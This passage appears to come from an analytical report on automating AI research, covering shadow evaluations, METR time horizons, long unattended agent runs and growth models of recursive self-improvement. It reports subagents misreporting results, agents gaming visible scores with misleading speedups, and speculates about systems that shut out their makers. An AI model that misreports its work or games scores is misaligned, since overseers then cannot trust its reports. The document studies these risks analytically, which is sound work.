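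The team found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look stronger. This is encouraging, because an AI working alone might cheat, as one of Eurisko's rules did. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case.

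Anthropic's agents did far better on weak-to-strong supervision, probably in large part because they could try an idea, see whether their score rose, and keep or discard it. The shadow agents had a list of complaints from reviewers and had to work out which ones were fatal.

How far an AI could get without people therefore depends on how much of AI development consists of raising scores on existing tests. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most of the work is of that kind, a system left alone could make a great deal of progress using the tests its makers left behind. But agents eventually score about as high as a test allows, as they did with CORE-Bench. The system would then have to invent a new test and judge whether it measured anything useful, which is much closer to what the shadow agents failed to do.

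The AI reviewers might offer a way around this. A model that could reliably tell good research from bad would give agents something like a score for open questions, which developers could use in training. The shadow evaluations can't show whether such a model already exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### What the laboratories record

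A third kind of evidence is AI companies' records of the research that their staff and agents do every day. These records cover far more work than any experiment, including work that no outsider could recreate, but the companies decide what to publish. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a CSET workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) judged the available evidence insufficient and too dependent on patchy voluntary releases. Kirgis and colleagues give an example. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. The 81-page safety document about the models doesn't mention this.

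OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, and is weak evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace.

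OpenAI's figures on human help are more useful here. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. The others needed none, which is a real achievement for tasks of that length. But the figure covers only tasks that succeeded, and it doesn't show how the assisted ones would have turned out without help. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably favour those they expect an agent to manage. An automatic classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the result was uncertain.

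OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by research phase. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with marked growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text they produced. That measure could mislead, because an important decision, such as "drop this project," can be very short. OpenAI's statement that people still make such decisions is better evidence about the Decide phase.

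Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch's scale to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude performs at each level. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached level 5. Anthropic drew its evidence from Slack messages and other internal records, and says it used its own models to rate the work.

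At level 4, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work, so the 26% figure does not mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research would continue without people. It does show how quickly the human role is shrinking, if the ratings are sound and Anthropic applied the same standard in both months.

Some other company statistics are even weaker evidence of research ability. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work, according to a filing for the company's stock-market listing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A company has legal reasons to be accurate in such a filing, but it also has commercial reasons to sound impressive. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that an earlier report of Anthropic's staff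 merging eight times as much code as before did not mean they were doing eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Surveying staff has problems too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. After later getting much closer access to the company, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's researchers used its models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

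Almost all of these records describe agents that people are helping, which limits what they can show about an AI whose makers are gone. An internal Anthropic study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Some of that waiting is harmless. An agent that finishes its work in the evening will sit idle until its user returns, and a developer could tell it to start something else. But some agents are waiting for a decision or an approval, and if nobody came back, a system that depended on those answers would have to supply them itself or stop. People were writing less of the code, but the study also found that the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI had risen from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

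### Scoring Claude Opus 4.8 phase by phase

Claude Opus 4.8 is a good example because the shadow evaluations tested it on most of the research process and produced detailed logs. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may well do better. The scores below use Epoch's scale, adjusted to reflect how much of each phase people could have left to the agent and still got acceptable research. Scores based only on human involvement would be close to 5 in every phase because the agents did nearly everything themselves, yet both papers failed. The scores are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move most of them by a point.

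| Phase | Score | Evidence from the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | 1 | People chose both questions. The agents gave up their main aims within about ten hours and finished with most of their credits unspent |
| Design | 2 | The first hypotheses were sensible. The experiments were too small and relied on hand-picked or artificial data |
| Build | 4 | The agents wrote all the code they needed, but their datasets were poor |
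| Run | 4 | They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines. People had to patch one bug in the harness |
| Analyze | 2 | They caught a statistical error and five false reports from subagents, then drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts |
| Communicate | 2 | They produced complete papers that were too long and, before the rewrite, very hard to read |

The average of 2.5 means little, because excellent code does not make up for an experiment that wasn't worth running. The 4 for Run also covers only fairly small experiments. The agents did not have to keep a cluster of thousands of chips working or serve a model to the public, both of which Epoch includes in that phase.

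Some scores would change with the task. On a problem that can be scored automatically, Design and Analyze might both rise to 4, judging by Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. Communicate would matter less, since an agent can pass a successful training recipe to its copies without writing a good paper. Decide would stay at 1, because people would still have chosen the problem and how to score it.

That weakness does little harm in an unattended run, but it would matter in an abandoned system or one that had shut out its makers. Based on this record, either system would probably build and run its experiments competently but keep working on a question it should have dropped.

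## Measuring how long unsupervised research stays productive

The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days, but an abandoned system might have years. METR's 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do on their own, shows how hard a task an agent can manage, expressed in hours of human work. It doesn't estimate how much of that time a system could use.

### What a time horizon measures

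METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred-plus tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates or test runs. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task, and a program scores the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the last step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to fitting this curve:

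p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems solved in a row as 1,000 one-hour tasks, not as one long task. The parts of a long task depend on one another, as in debugging a system where every fix exposes a new problem. An agent could therefore run for a month without attempting a task that METR would consider longer than an afternoon's work.

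The people METR hires are also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

Recent values are very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest tasks. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that the newest models failed few of its tasks. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing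 tasks.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), revised its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The 16-hour figure is therefore best treated as a minimum for one model on the older tests. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the strongest models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but he extrapolated this from Anthropic's own index of model capability.

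Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reproduces Todd's estimate and argues that such numbers greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Using data from inside two AI companies, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. That adjustment is disputable, but only a very large error would close the gap.

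METR's tasks are tidier than most research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, the agent never has to work with other agents, and mistakes have severe consequences in few tasks. In a research run that lasts for weeks, an early mistake can spoil much of what follows.

### Projecting a 16-hour horizon onto a 1,000-hour project

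The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for estimating success on longer tasks. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, with hours again meaning human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon has about an 18% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, which lasts 2.5 half-lives. A 1,000-hour project, roughly six months of full-time work, lasts 62.5 half-lives, and the agent's chance of finishing it is less than one in a billion billion.

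We can test the constant-failure-rate model against METR's 80% horizons. With a 16-hour half-life, it predicts an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam gives 4 hours, both below the prediction. The mismatch was proportionally much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

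These models therefore become unreliable on shorter tasks than the constant rate predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length require different skills. METR found that on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's model would predict roughly even odds of success on each task. An agent that lacks a skill can fail a short task that requires it but complete a much longer one that doesn't.

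The same unevenness makes the outlook for long projects less bleak. If we instead draw METR's logistic curve through the 16-hour and 3-hour-6-minute points, the chance of success is about 32% on a 40-hour task and 3% on a 1,000-hour project. Both estimates extend the curve well beyond the range METR considers reliable. They mainly show that two reasonable curves can agree at 16 hours but differ greatly at 1,000.

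Neither curve accounts for an agent that checks its work at set points and goes back when something is wrong. Suppose the 1,000-hour project can be divided into 125 eight-hour pieces. Under Ord's model, the agent has a 71% chance of getting each piece right. If it can reliably detect a bad piece and try again, it will need about 1.4 attempts per piece on average. The project then takes about 41% more work than if every piece had succeeded the first time, but without checks the agent had almost no chance of finishing.

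A small flaw in the checking removes much of that gain. If the check lets through 5% of the bad pieces, the chance that all 125 accepted pieces are sound falls to 8%. If it lets through 1%, the chance is 60%. These figures assume that a single bad piece ruins the project, which is often too strict, but real checks can be much worse than these. In one study that METR's *Notes* summarises, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests, compared with about 2% of accepted pieces being bad in the 5% example.

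Repeated attempts also help only when failure is partly due to luck, so they would not help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. But agents have become better at recovering from errors, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to this and to greater reliability, along with better reasoning and tool use.

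In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that we have no data at 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. This is a serious gap for an AI working without people, because a failure that a supervisor would fix in a minute could end the project.

Mistakes can matter less in research than in a pass-or-fail task. An agent that keeps its best result so far loses only the time it spent on a failed experiment. It can continue for months without failing outright while making less and less progress.

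### Where long runs slow down

METR has tried to measure this slowdown in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an agent and people would produce the same improvement. People become cheaper than the agent when spending exceeds that budget.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 to make training 1% faster. Six AI models worked on the problem separately, with up to $10,000 for each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from two older models turned out to be random noise. METR's estimates of the expenditure horizon ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best agents lost their cost advantage over people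 after fairly little spending. The agents started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so easy gains were scarce.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks. They asked it to design an unusual image classifier that compares different features across a whole picture instead of parts of the picture. This ruled out most standard recipes. The agent chose each idea, wrote the code, ran one experiment and kept the change only if accuracy improved. It tested roughly 100 ideas and used about 2,400 hours of computing on graphics chips. For about 90% of the ten weeks, it was waiting for training to finish or for a machine to become free.

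The agent's first successful change accounted for about 80% of its total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Four of its first six ideas improved accuracy, as did five of the next seven. It then plateaued, with only six of 29 ideas helping, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. It could still produce plausible ideas, but nearly all were changes to settings, and it didn't recognise that this approach was exhausted.

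Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to published research, explicitly allowed it to change the model's code, and told it to base its ideas on earlier work. The share of ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and 38% of the new ideas succeeded. Accuracy eventually rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The underlying language model had not changed, so the recovery must have come from what the agent was now able or encouraged to do. Several conditions changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

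The recovery was also temporary, and the researchers had to point out another plateau in the next phase. In the last phase, on a much larger image collection, 18 ideas raised accuracy by a total of 0.26 points. The agent wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation on the same component.

The researchers recorded seven interventions between the opening instructions and the end of the project. They left individual experiments to the agent but gave it new tools, moved it to harder problems and pushed it towards bolder ideas. Without these interventions, the agent would probably have stayed on its first plateau. An abandoned system might avoid this if its makers had given it broad permissions from the start, but permissions might not be enough, since this agent also failed to follow its own advice to change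 direction.

The workflow was partly to blame for the plateau. The agent had to discard any change that didn't help immediately, so it could not keep a slightly worse design that might have led to a better one. The study has only one run and no human researcher for comparison, so we can't rule out that a different workflow would have shortened the plateau.

*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) reports a run of more than 30 days in which a system planned machine-learning experiments, launched them, read the results and chose what to try next. It completed over 500 cycles across four projects. In the best project, it tried more than 200 experiments and improved the main measure by 52% over the starting point. Most of that gain came in the first 50 experiments.

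A person gave instructions every three to five days, mainly to change direction, for example by switching to another type of model. The month of continuous operation therefore consisted of much shorter stretches of independent research. Zhang developed the system, wrote the report alone and did not compare the results with those of a human researcher. There is also some doubt about the duration, because 200 experiments in one project would take at least 50 days at the reported rate of two to four a day.

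The third run was shorter, but the system worked on a research agent's own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. One agent rewrites another agent's harness. The rewritten agent then tries to improve programs on a set of research tasks, and AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if those programs score higher than before on hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so a version can't score higher just by using more compute.

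During eight days without human intervention, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The sixth and seventh came at steps 63 and 85, so progress continued after the early gains. The agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while a version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task AIDE² had used to choose between rewrites.

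Two repeat runs also produced improvements, but kept only two and four rewrites. The language models inside the agents stayed the same. The main run also used the engineers' rewriting agent throughout, so the improved agents did not improve themselves. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent in charge of the rewriting, and it did about as well as the engineers' version. The scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782 over three runs each, with too much variation to say which was better.

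All three runs are evidence mainly about the unattended case. People built the systems, chose the objectives and provided the computers, and in the two longer runs they also returned to redirect the work. AIDE² comes closest to a system left alone, but it ran for only eight days and had a reliable way to score its progress.

### How work outlasts a model's memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its work often gets worse as the text grows. A research run of several weeks produces far more text than fits in this window. The usual solution is to store the full record outside the model and give the model a selection from it at each step.

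Safdar and Saadeldin made their agent record every idea in a fixed format, with the reason for it, the change, the budget and the result. The agent read this log at the start of each session. When the researchers briefly dropped the format to save text, the agent's decisions became noticeably worse. When the log later grew too long, they had the agent write a short summary of the project's findings. Accepted designs also remained in version control, software that stores successive versions of code, so the agent's work could survive a crash or a bad edit.

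Zhang limited Deep Researcher Agent's memory to about 5,000 characters, roughly two pages. Up to 3,000 of them held a project description written by a person, which the agent could not change. The rest held a log of important results and the 15 most recent decisions. When the results section was full, the system deleted its oldest entry.

This kept the memory the same size however long the agent ran, and the fixed description helped the agent stick to its goal. But at two to four experiments a day, 15 decisions cover about a week at most. After that, nothing in the memory would necessarily stop the agent from repeating an early failure. The fixed description could also become a problem for an abandoned system, since nobody could update a goal that no longer made sense.

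AIDE² found a similar solution without being told to look for one. Its original research agent put the whole history of a run into most prompts. The final version used a short summary instead, which made its typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. If at least 15% of recent attempts had bugs, the agent also received reminders of up to three recurring errors.

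Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, go further and discard every conversation. To show what can happen when agents keep long-running conversations, they describe a run of CORAL, a rival system that does so. The run had a budget of one billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but its last improvement came at 231 million. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions used no tools. Restarting the agents didn't help, because CORAL reopened the same conversations in which they had decided to stop.

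In the stateless system, the harness stores the candidate programs and their measured scores, and starts each session with a clean context. One agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of everything tried so far and decides which experiments to run. The other agents, called Workers, carry them out, each seeing only its assignment, its current program and the latest feedback. This division of work also reduces duplicated effort. In another CORAL run, two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score.

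Zhang and colleagues compared their stateless system with CORAL and two other systems on Anthropic's problem of making a program run in fewer processor cycles. With OpenAI's Codex agents, all three of its runs beat all nine runs of the other systems. It also matched the best rival's average final result with 93% fewer tokens.

The token budget affected which system looked better. On four large software projects, the stateless system was behind the best rival after 175 million tokens and ahead after 700 million. Isolating the Workers from one another also mattered more over time. Without isolation, the result was 5 to 11 cycles worse after an additional 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles worse over a full run of one billion. A short test could therefore favour a system that does poorly over a longer run.

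These comparisons have limits. Zhang and colleagues designed the winning system. Most of the main comparisons on other tasks used one run per method, because long runs can cost thousands of dollars. Every task had an automatic score. A fresh start can let an agent drop its earlier conclusion that there is nothing left to try, but the stored scores still have to be correct.

### Signs of failure in the records

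People who leave an agent running for weeks need a way to tell whether it is doing productive work or just staying busy, and the long runs suggest what to look for.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | The agent declares its work finished or optimal, and uses few or no tools although budget remains | The CORAL run; the shadow evaluations also left days unused |
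| Repeating variations | Many rejected changes in a row affect the same component or setting | Five failed variations on one component in Safdar and Saadeldin's last phase |
| Gaming the score | The score that the agent can see rises, but hidden tests or real use show no matching gain | Graphics-chip programs that were fast only in an isolated test |
| Losing the goal | New entries follow from the latest success and no longer refer to the original instructions | Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ignored several directions listed in its instructions |
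| Building on a false result | An improvement disappears when someone repeats the test, or a finding from one setting goes unchecked in another | Training settings that helped on small images and hurt on a harder collection |

Gaming the score can be hard to notice because the visible record looks like success. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it by asking agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then inserting those programs into real training runs. AIDE²'s final agent still produced misleading gains in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for its original agent and 39% for the engineers' version. The improvement is encouraging, especially because AIDE² had not selected for it.

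A false result can do more damage the longer a run continues. If AIDE² accepts a worse rewrite because of a lucky score, that rewrite becomes the starting point for everything that follows. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had a related problem when it moved to a harder image collection. It kept several training settings that had worked before and retested them only after the researchers told it to.

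Noticing these signs does little good unless something changes in response. In an unattended run, a person can read the log a week later and correct the agent. In the other three kinds of absence, the system would have to correct itself, but Safdar and Saadeldin's agent wrote that it was stuck and did not act on it. A harness can force some corrections. For instance, AIDE²'s final agent tries a different strategy on its best solution every five steps, whether or not it appears to be stuck. A program could also rerun experiments that gave surprising results, or count sessions in which an agent used no tools.

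## Estimating whether each improvement makes the next one easier

AIDE², the system that rewrites research agents, made one of them better at its research tasks but not noticeably better at improving agents. A system like that can keep making progress as long as good ideas remain, but its progress doesn't accelerate. Economists have a simple model that distinguishes this case from one in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

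### The growth model and its dividing line

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, training a model to a given level takes half as much compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation in general. With R for research effort, it amounts to:

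growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the starting speed. The exponent λ, the return to research effort, measures how strongly progress responds to more work. If λ is 0.7, a 10% increase in effort speeds up progress by about 7%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same effort.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose that AI does all of it instead, on a fixed set of chips. The simple model assumes that when the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. R then rises in step with A, and the equation shrinks to:

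growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore take the same time if λ = β, get shorter if λ > β, and get longer if λ < β. The feedback strength is λ/β, so doublings get shorter when it is above 1.

The table sets β at 1 and lets the first doubling take six months.

| λ | Feedback strength | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
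|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 7 or 8 weeks | 35 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. A feedback strength of 0.7 delays that result but doesn't prevent it, so an abandoned system could keep improving for years, though more and more slowly. Its power supply would also have to last for years, since the tenth doubling alone takes more than three years.

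At a feedback strength of 1.2, the model's doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. No real software can become infinitely efficient, so λ or β must change at some point, and a feedback strength above 1 today supports predictions only about the near future. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate two ideas that people often confuse. In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress speeds up although nobody adds labour or compute. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Good's argument also has a gap, because in their model a machine could design better machines and the process could still fizzle out.

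### One number for many kinds of progress

The model treats software as a single quantity, but training an AI system has several stages, and AI speeds up some of them far more than others. Suppose two stages each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one by a factor of a thousand while the other stays the same. Total compute falls by just under half, and further work on the first stage barely reduces it.

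Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some stages also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

The loop could also accelerate narrowly. It needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and a system might become extremely good at those while its judgement about what to research barely changed. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They add that a narrow system might still happen to discover something with wide effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

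Waiting time is also missing. A thousand copies of an AI can't finish a ten-week series of experiments in an afternoon if each experiment depends on the previous result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway process even after AI has taken over research.

### How a fixed supply of chips can cap the loop

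AI researchers would use chips for thinking, which means running models that come up with ideas and write code. They would also use chips for experiments, which mostly means training trial models to test the ideas. Let N be the amount of thinking, which grows with A, and let E be the amount of experimenting. If the stock of chips is fixed and each experiment needs as much computing as before, E stays at 1. The outcome then depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for more experiments. In the next table, λ stays at 1.2 and β at 1, and all three cases start at the same speed.

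| Can thinking replace experiments? | Research effort R | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | N | 35 months |
| Partly | √(N × E) | 29 years |
| Only up to a point | 2 / (1/N + 1/E) | Almost 350 years |

In the last case R cannot exceed 2, however large N becomes, because having more ideas doesn't give the system more chips. Once its research effort has levelled off, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The middle case has no ceiling, but the feedback strength falls from 1.2 to 0.6, which turns acceleration into a slowdown.

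These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the last row is a severe case because it assumes that better software never reduces the compute an experiment needs. Doubling A, by definition, halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If researchers can learn what they need from models of that level, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, E grows along with A, and the cap disappears. But the cap stays if they have to test each idea at the size of the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiments grows with the size of training runs.

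There is little evidence on either side. The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. A company that could have replaced those experiments with less expensive reasoning would have had strong reason to do so, although the models of 2024 were much worse at that reasoning. Two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to measure how well one substitutes for the other, but their results were inconclusive.

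The final training run sets a separate limit. Hans Gundlach and others found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, a finding the economics paper discusses. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A also reaches 100, and after that they add nothing. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have larger runs. A system that couldn't get more chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that help without a larger run.

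AI companies have avoided most of these limits by buying more chips. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a system is merely unattended, its makers can keep buying chips for it. An abandoned system has, at best, the chips it started with, and fewer as they fail. Losing half of them would halve both the thinking and the experiments it could do, which would cut the growth rate by more than half if λ is 1.2. The system could escape this limit by earning money and spending it on compute, but only while there were people to sell it.

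An abandoned system would also receive no new data from people. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning that much of the improvement attributed to better software comes from better training material. Developers seem able to make some of these gains, such as filtering out bad text, only once. The rest may be easier to automate, since AI systems can invent new practice problems. That works best where a program can check the answers, so a system cut off from people would have far more new material for mathematics than for research judgement. Other researchers have argued that most progress comes from getting more out of the same data. If so, the shortage would matter less.

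### Estimates of the feedback strength today

Automation breaks the link that the simple model takes for granted, in which twice the efficiency brings exactly twice the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three factors:

- the return to research, which is λ/β
- the extra research effort that a more capable model provides
- the extra capability that more efficient software provides

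The simple model assumes that the last two multiply to 1. For a real company, the product of all three has to exceed 1.

They put the first factor at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second factor must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the upgrade had raised its research productivity by 15%.

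Nobody has measured this directly, so the economists use a rough substitute. They compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a compounding gain of about 9% per point, and the feedback strength comes to roughly 0.6.

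Self-reports of this kind are usually too high, and the economists say the fourfold figure very likely is too. A lower figure would imply even weaker feedback. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points are probably worth more than early ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The answer depends even more on how fast software efficiency has been growing. The paper lists several estimates. Putting each of them into the same calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

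| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied feedback strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 0.5 |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 0.6 |
| 10 times | All stages | 1.2 |

The break-even point is a gain of about seven times a year. If the tenfold estimate, made by Anson Ho of Epoch AI in 2026, is right and research effort has only been tripling, the feedback would already be above 1. Effort may well have grown faster than that, which would make the feedback lower. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable as a best guess, but its inputs could support the opposite.

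The same paper also estimates the second factor another way. Older research on the trade-off between model size and thinking time implies that one more point on the index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. That gain counts only in proportion to AI labour's share of the research budget, so AI labour would have to make up at least half of the budget to reach the 15% threshold.

Companies don't publish the share of their research budgets that goes to AI labour. It is rising quickly at OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A system without people would pay no salaries, so AI labour would probably take a larger share of its budget than of any company's. The feedback from each improvement to the next could then be stronger than at a company, if the system could do all the development work itself.

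Forecasts differ as much as the estimates do. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, while the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. Kwa's simple model, published by METR in February 2026, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027. None of these predicts the feedback strength itself, which could stay below 1 even if all the research were automated.

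### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence for a strong loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and held around 15 interviews with key staff.

By one estimate, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by the company's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of the speed-up on well-specified tasks was about two, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

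METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that figure quite uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic without AI help would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

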